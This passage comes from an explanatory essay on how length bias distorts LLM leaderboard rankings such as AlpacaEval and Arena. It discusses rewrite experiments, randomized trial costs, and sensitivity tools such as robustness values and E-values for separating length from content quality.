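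One example is an informal forum post about the controls in shooting games, written partly in lower case. The original scored 0.117 and the longer rewrite 0.155, an apparent gain of 0.038. When GPT-4o rewrote the longer version to make it shorter, the score fell only to 0.147. Most of the gain had come from changes that remained after the shortening, and the difference between the long and short rewrites was 0.007.

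The method assumes that the editor's unintended changes are the same on average in both directions, and that their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of the attribute under study. Reber and colleagues tested it on a classifier that judges whether film reviews are positive, where length should have almost no effect. They selected reviews so that the long ones were increasingly likely to be positive. As they did, a simple comparison of long and short reviews found a growing length effect and a single rewrite gave an increasingly negative one, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

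With actual reward models, the simple comparison gave much larger length effects than the double rewrite. Reber and colleagues suggest that the "length bias" others have reported may mainly be an artefact of simple comparisons. They also tested a reward model whose developers had tried to reduce the length bias of an earlier one. The improvement was smaller than it first appeared, and the correction may have accidentally penalized complexity.

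The assumption that unintended changes cancel is harder to defend for length than for most attributes. When GPT-4o was asked to lengthen a bare list of the advantages of solid-state drives, it added explanations to the items. Shortening tends to remove such material, so these changes go in opposite directions and do not cancel. The double rewrite therefore measures the effect of extra length together with that of whatever the rewriting model adds to reach it. If both usually raise the score, a small combined effect means that each is small. That conclusion applies only to the reward models tested, not to AlpacaEval's judge or human voters.

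### Arena's trials and a more informative design

In 2024, Arena hoped for randomized trials of length and formatting, but neither the later analysis of tone nor Agent Arena was such a trial. In October 2026, Zilinskas and colleagues wrote that Arena's 2024 analysis could not determine whether style was a bias or a signal of quality.

A trial could answer that question by varying length and content independently. For the question about freezing rice, researchers could prepare four answers, with and without the warning about warm rice, at 50 and 150 words. Each visitor would compare one of these, chosen at random, with an opposing answer that stays the same for everyone. The difference in win rate between the 50-word and 150-word versions with the same content would measure visitors' preference for length, and the difference between versions of the same length would measure the value of the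 warning.

*Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) varied length in this way with human judges. The researchers chose one review for each of ten scientific papers and lengthened it by hand, taking care not to improve it. The 458 evaluators did not know the experiment was about length. Editing by hand is slower than using a language model, but it lets researchers check every added sentence.

The results would also directly test AlpacaEval's regression or Arena's style control. Researchers could fit the regression to ordinary answers, use it to predict how votes would change between the short and long versions, and compare the prediction with the actual votes. If the regression predicted a larger effect of length than the trial found, it would be removing content along with bias.

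Detecting a 5-point effect of length would take about 3,100 votes at the usual 80% power and 5% significance level. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* took a median of 1.92 minutes per comparison, so the votes would take about 100 hours. At $125 an hour, the lower of the two rates *JudgmentBench* uses to value lawyers' time, they would cost about $12,400. Checking the content would cost more. With four versions for each of 500 prompts, there would be 2,000 texts to check. Scoring an answer against a list of criteria took a median of 4.73 minutes in *JudgmentBench*. At that pace, the checking would take 158 hours and cost about $19,700. Machine rewriting would add little to the cost, since Reber and colleagues paid roughly $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice.

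Such a trial measures what judges value, but it does not rank models. Ranking them would require the randomly assigned word limits described earlier, with each model writing its own answers. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) shows how to analyse such an experiment. It gave versions of a model targets of 100, 200, 400 and 800 characters and compared results by assigned target rather than actual length. The training under study had changed how much the model wrote, so adjusting for actual length would have removed part of the training's effect. The researchers did not truncate answers, because that could have deleted statements they wanted to count.

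The trial should include several limits and record correctness as well as votes. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) tested seven models on 115 problems where larger models had done worse than smaller ones. It measured accuracy with and without word limits, which were under 50 words for mathematics and under 10 words for reading comprehension. As the title indicates, a word limit can change which model does better, so a ranking at 100 words may not hold at 300.

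Against a common opponent, about 780 votes would be enough to distinguish a 55% win rate from 50%. Testing ten models at three length limits would therefore take 23,400 votes, or about $94,000 at the same speed and hourly rate. A public arena would not have to pay its voters, and it would need less than a fifth as many votes as the 137,000 French votes that Zilinskas and colleagues analysed. The main drawback for the arena would be that some visitors would get shorter or longer answers than they wanted.

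## What remains without the causal assumptions

Even without such a trial, a leaderboard's adjusted scores describe the verdicts it has collected. Assumptions much weaker than the causal reading requires can also bound how far a score may be from a measure of quality.

### An adjusted score as a reweighted average

Suppose a model's answers are longer than its opponent's on 80% of prompts, equally long on 15% and shorter on 5%.

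| Model's answer | Win rate | Weight in the raw score | Weight if only equal lengths count | Weight in a straight-line regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 70% | 80% | 0% | 28% |
| Equal | 50% | 15% | 100% | 44% |
| Shorter | 30% | 5% | 0% | 28% |
| Weighted average | | 65% | 50% | 50% |

The raw win rate is 0.80 × 70 + 0.15 × 50 + 0.05 × 30 = 65%. Putting all the weight on comparisons of equal length gives 50%. Both figures are averages of the same verdicts with different weights, so neither depends on an assumption about why longer answers win.

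A regression also changes the weights, but it uses data from the other two groups. If we code the length gap as 1, 0 or −1 and fit a straight line to the wins and losses, the line's value at zero is the average in the last column. The longer and shorter groups get equal weight, which brings the average length gap to zero. Each comparison in the small "shorter" group therefore counts about 5.6 times as much as it does in the raw score. A logistic regression has no fixed weights of this kind, but it uses the other groups' data in a similar way and also gives 50% here.

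Borrowing from comparisons of unequal length makes the estimate more precise. With 805 comparisons, the standard error is about 4.5 points for the equal-length group alone and 2.9 points for the regression. But the analyst has to assume that the win rate follows the fitted line. If the model won 56% of the comparisons at equal length instead of 50%, the regression estimate would be 53%.

This reading breaks down when a model never matches its opponent's length. For the earlier model whose answers were always 1 or 3 standard deviations longer, AlpacaEval's tanh curve gives

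log-odds at equal length = 4.26 × (log-odds at the smaller gap) − 3.26 × (log-odds at the larger gap).

One of the weights is negative, so the result is not an average of any set of verdicts. Even the descriptive reading needs overlap.

Where there is overlap, the description shows whether a model's lead is confined to the comparisons in which it wrote more. It can also predict the win rate on a new set of comparisons with a different mix of length gaps, as long as the win rate within each group stays the same. It cannot predict how the win rate would change if the developer made the model write less.

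*Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research* (VanderWeele and Ding, 2017) asks researchers to test how sensitive their results are to unmeasured confounding in every observational study that assesses causality, but exempts strictly descriptive or predictive work. That exemption could apply to a leaderboard if its scores were described as associations.

Researchers do not always keep to such language. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, studied which traits of an answer appeal to people and to model judges, such as fulfilling a sensitive request instead of refusing it. For each trait, they fitted a logistic regression with a term for the difference in word count. They then averaged the change in the predicted win rate when the trait switched from one answer to the other and the lengths stayed the same. In their appendix,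 they introduce this "length-controlled" figure as a "directional association", but a few lines later they write that the regression "estimates the effect" of the trait. The data support an association, but they support calling it an effect only if nothing unmeasured accompanies the trait. The figure also differs from AlpacaEval's, which sets every length gap to zero instead of keeping the actual gaps.

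### From no assumptions to two weak ones

Suppose we want to know how often the model in the table would win if someone made its answers the same length as its opponent's on every prompt. We have verdicts at equal length for only 15% of the prompts. The model might lose on all the others or win on all of them, so its win rate could be anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5%. Ding and VanderWeele (2016) observe in *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* that assumption-free bounds on natural direct effects are also often too wide to be useful.

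Two assumptions narrow the range a great deal if the aim is to measure quality, meaning the win rate if the judge ignored length and read the answers as written:

- The judge never penalizes length as such (λ is not negative).
- A model's longer answers never carry less content than its shorter ones (κb is not negative).

Neither part of the length coefficient is then negative. The raw score includes both parts and the adjusted score removes both, while a quality-only score would remove only the taste for length. It must therefore lie between the other two, which are 50% and 65% in the example.

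The result holds even if a model's usual length has a different cause from the variation in length between its answers. As derived earlier, the adjustment's error depends only on the content that varies with length across prompts. But the interval is calculated as if the regression's curve and coefficient were correct, so it doesn't account for bad extrapolation.

Either assumption can fail. Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the shorter answer in Soumik's padded pairs, and if a model rambles on questions it can't answer well, its longest answers will be its worst. In those cases the quality-only score can lie outside the interval.

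On the March 2024 AlpacaEval leaderboard, gpt4's interval runs from 23.6% (raw) to 38.1% (adjusted), and the Snorkel model's runs from 30.0% (adjusted) to 34.9% (raw). Snorkel's interval lies entirely inside gpt4's, so the two assumptions are not enough to determine which model gave better answers.

They do settle the order of Snorkel and Mistral Medium. In the table that Dubois and colleagues published, Mistral Medium scores 21.9% raw and 28.6% adjusted, and Snorkel's lower score is 1.4 points above the higher of these. The table gives no standard errors, so sampling error could still account for a gap this small.

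Such clear cases are rare. The top fifteen rows of the table contain 14 models besides the baseline, which form 91 pairs. Only 12 of those pairs have intervals that don't overlap.

### How much of the length effect could be content?

A further assumption settles many more pairs. Let *s* be the share of the length association that comes from content, so that *s* = κb / (λ + κb). Then, on the log-odds scale,

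quality-only score = adjusted score + *s* × (raw score − adjusted score).

The adjusted score is right at *s* = 0 (pure bias) and the raw score at *s* = 1 (all content). For the two models whose order was undetermined, the log-odds are as follows:

- gpt4 has −0.485 adjusted and −1.175 raw, so its quality-only score is −0.485 − 0.689*s*.
- Snorkel has −0.847 adjusted and −0.623 raw, so its quality-only score is −0.847 + 0.224*s*.

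If *s* is the same for both models, they are level when 0.362 = 0.913*s*, or *s* ≈ 0.40. gpt4 is ahead only if content accounts for less than about 40% of the length association.

| Share that is content | gpt4 | Snorkel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.1% | 30.0% |
| 0.25 | 34.1% | 31.2% |
| 0.40 | 31.8% | 31.9% |
| 0.50 | 30.4% | 32.4% |
| 0.75 | 26.8% | 33.6% |
| 1 | 23.6% | 34.9% |

The calculation is approximate, because an exact version would apply *s* to each of the 805 instructions and then average the probabilities. The choice of scale seems to matter little here, since the same calculation in percentage points gives a switch at 0.42.

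The assumption that both models have the same share matters more. gpt4 would stay ahead until its own share reached 0.53 if Snorkel's extra length were pure padding, but only until 0.20 if it were all content. The shares could well differ, because gpt4 wrote less than the baseline and Snorkel, after training on preference data, wrote more.

Some comparisons do not depend on the value of *s*, as long as it is the same for both models. Claude 3 Opus scored 29.0% raw and 40.4% adjusted, ahead of gpt4 on both measures, so it leads at every value of *s*, although the two intervals overlap. Of the 91 pairs, 53 keep the same order on both measures. For the other 38, the value of *s* at which the order switches is a simple measure of how secure the adjusted ranking is. Opus keeps its adjusted lead over Snorkel up to *s* = 0.63, so its lead is more secure than gpt4's lead over Snorkel.

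The value of *s* on AlpacaEval is unknown, but the matched-length comparisons by Hu and colleagues allow a rough guess. If we treat their matched win rates as quality-only scores, the share is 0.11 for GPT-4's detailed answers, 0.30 for its concise ones and 0.38 for those from the "quality" prompt. All three are below 0.40, but 0.38 is too close to 0.40 to be reassuring. Matching changed the content of the opponent's answers as well as their length, so the matched win rate is only a proxy for a quality-only score.

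### The robustness value

Statisticians have developed general methods for this kind of question. *Making sense of sensitivity* (Cinelli and Hazlett, 2020) starts from the same omitted-variable bias and describes it as a confounder's "impact times its imbalance". In the length regression, the impact is κ, the judge's response to quality, and the imbalance is *b*, the quality that comes with each unit of length.

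Impact and imbalance depend on the units of the confounder, and quality has no natural unit. Cinelli and Hazlett therefore use the partial R², which is the share of a variable's remaining variation that the confounder explains once the regression has accounted for everything measured. Their **robustness value** is the partial R² that a confounder would need with both the treatment and the outcome to reduce a coefficient by a chosen proportion *q*:

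RV = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²), where f = q × |t| / √(degrees of freedom).

Here *t* is the coefficient divided by its standard error. For a leaderboard, the treatment is the length difference, the outcome is the verdict and *q* plays the same role as *s*. Setting *q* to 1 gives the confounding needed to remove the length coefficient, and setting it to 0.4 gives the confounding needed for 40% of the coefficient to be due to content.

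We can approximate these figures for two of the regressions described earlier by calculating *t* from their published intervals. The results are rough because Cinelli and Hazlett designed the method for linear regression, and both regressions are logistic.

| | Compar:IA | RSI Arena, second round |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 127,092 | 1,096 |
| Approximate *t* for length | 6.9 | 4.9 |
| Robustness value, removing the coefficient | 1.9% | 14% |
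| Robustness value, reducing it by 40% | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The Compar:IA coefficient is much more precise than RSI Arena's but far easier to explain away, since an unmeasured trait would only need to account for 1.9% of the remaining variation in both length and votes. Cinelli and Hazlett stress that a larger sample does not make a result more robust to confounding. Robustness depends on how much of the outcome the treatment explains, and length explains very little of these French votes once the regression includes twelve other features. The comparison is not quite fair to Compar:IA, because RSI Arena's regression has only four style features and leaves more for an unmeasured trait to explain.

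Quality probably affects votes much more than it affects length. According to *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026), a confounder that explains less of either length or votes than the robustness value must explain more of the other to remove the coefficient. Cinelli and Hazlett also suggest reporting an extreme case, in which the confounder explains all the remaining variation in the outcome. In RSI Arena, such a confounder would need to explain only about 2% of the remaining variation in length to remove the coefficient, so the robustness value of 14% is less reassuring than it seems.

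Applying the method to gpt4 and Snorkel would require AlpacaEval to publish the standard error of each model's length coefficient. Someone would then have to decide how strong unmeasured quality is likely to be. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) notes that such methods usually require direct judgements about the plausible size of the bias.

Cinelli and Hazlett anchor that judgement by computing the bias from a confounder as strong as some measured variable, or a multiple of it. On Arena, the measured variables are headers, lists and bold text. Correctness surely matters more to voters than headers do, so showing that a result survives a confounder as strong as headers would prove little. "As strong as" also has no single definition. *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) explains that the relative importance of measured and unmeasured variables can be defined in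 many ways, each leading to a different robustness check.

### The E-value

VanderWeele and Ding express the same idea in risk ratios. Their **E-value** is the smallest risk ratio that a confounder would need with both the treatment and the outcome to explain away an observed risk ratio RR:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

In one example, babies fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as babies fed only breast milk. The E-value is 7.2, so to explain the whole difference, a confounder such as smoking would need about a sevenfold association with both feeding and death.

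Analyses of votes produce odds ratios. When an outcome is common, as winning is, VanderWeele and Ding approximate the risk ratio by the square root of the odds ratio, which works very well when the probabilities are between 20% and 80%. LMSYS's length coefficient of 0.249 corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.28 and a risk ratio of about 1.13, so its E-value is 1.52. The Compar:IA estimate has an E-value of 1.25, or 1.20 for the lower end of its interval.

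An E-value of 1.52 describes a confounder with equally strong links to length and to winning. If one link is stronger, the other can be weaker and still explain away the result. Suppose the best answers win 90% of the time and the worst 10%, a ratio of 9. Quality could then explain away LMSYS's coefficient if the best answers were only 1.15 times as common among answers one standard deviation longer, which would not be surprising. The formula gives the maximum bias such a confounder could produce, so the actual bias may be smaller.

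*Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* recommends that researchers report the E-value for the confidence interval too, name the likely confounders and compare the E-value with associations for measured variables. A leaderboard's maintainers could name correctness, completeness and visible working as likely confounders. For the comparison, they would need to have graders score a sample of answers on each trait, then measure how strongly each trait is associated with length and with winning. The same grades would give a direct estimate of *s*, which would be more useful than the E-value.

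### Sensitivity analysis for mediation

Robustness values and E-values, as applied above, test the length coefficient. A ranking depends on the direct effect of the model, with length as a mediator. Ding and VanderWeele address exactly this design, in which researchers can randomize the exposure but not the mediator. Their method uses two numbers:

- how many times likelier a win is at the most favourable level of the unmeasured confounder than at the least favourable, among one model's answers of a given length
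- how many times more common some level of the confounder is for one model than for the other, among answers of the same length

The second number measures collider bias. It would be large in the example of the terse and verbose models. If two models have the same distribution of lengths whatever the prompt calls for, the number is 1 and there is no bias.

In the rice example, Model B wins 60% of the time at equal length and Model A wins 50%, a risk ratio of 1.2. To explain away that advantage, both numbers would have to exceed 1.2, and the larger would have to exceed 1.69.

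The method assumes that the exposure does not affect the unmeasured confounder. This is reasonable for a property of the prompt, such as how much detail the user wants, but false for the quality of an answer, which depends on the model that wrote it. *Does Adjusting for Causal Intermediate Confounders Resolve the Perinatal Crossover Paradox?* develops formulas that allow for some confounders affected by the exposure and others that are unmeasured. People who run a leaderboard with graded answers could use such formulas to examine how much the grades might have missed.

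Another approach doesn't require naming a confounder. An analyst fits one regression for length and another for preference, then considers how strongly their errors might be correlated. A positive correlation, ρ, would mean that answers longer than expected also do better than their length alone explains. *Exploring mechanisms of action in clinical trials of complex surgical interventions* notes that this approach works with a continuous mediator and a yes-or-no outcome, which fits length and votes. The analyst can recompute the direct effect for a range of values of ρ and see where the ranking changes.

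The verdicts place no limit on that range. *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (2010) proves that the data are compatible with any ρ between −1 and 1 and a mediated effect of any size. *Interpretable sensitivity analysis for the Baron-Kenny approach to mediation with unmeasured confounding* (2022) extends Cinelli and Hazlett's work to produce a robustness value for mediation. A leaderboard could print this single figure beside each direct effect, but readers would still have to judge whether confounding from unmeasured quality is that strong.

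### Publishing both scores

Because the verdicts reveal so little about *s*, there is a good case for publishing the raw and adjusted scores together. The gap between them shows how much a model's position depends on how length is treated. *Challenges in Statistics* reports a clear sense that decision makers value information about robustness in addition to estimates and standard errors. Publishing the second score is the easiest way for a leaderboard to provide that information.

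One objection to reporting two scores is that people use leaderboards to get a single ranking. Someone choosing a model has to pick one, and a developer comparing two training runs wants a single number to improve. Companies could also advertise whichever score makes their model look better.

The right default depends on the use. Dubois and colleagues list as a limitation their assumption that people want to compare models at equal length. The raw score is the better guide for someone who will use a model in its default form and whose tastes resemble the judge's. The adjusted score is better for a developer who wants a target that padding cannot easily raise. Either choice still leaves the question of how much length reflects content. Using the raw ranking to measure quality means setting *s* to 1, and using the adjusted ranking means setting it to 0, but there is little evidence for either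 extreme.

A leaderboard can keep a single order and show the uncertainty by listing each model's two ranks as a range. On the March 2024 leaderboard, gpt4 would be listed as 3rd to 11th, Snorkel as 2nd to 10th, and the GPT-4 Turbo baseline as 1st, since it ranks first on both measures.
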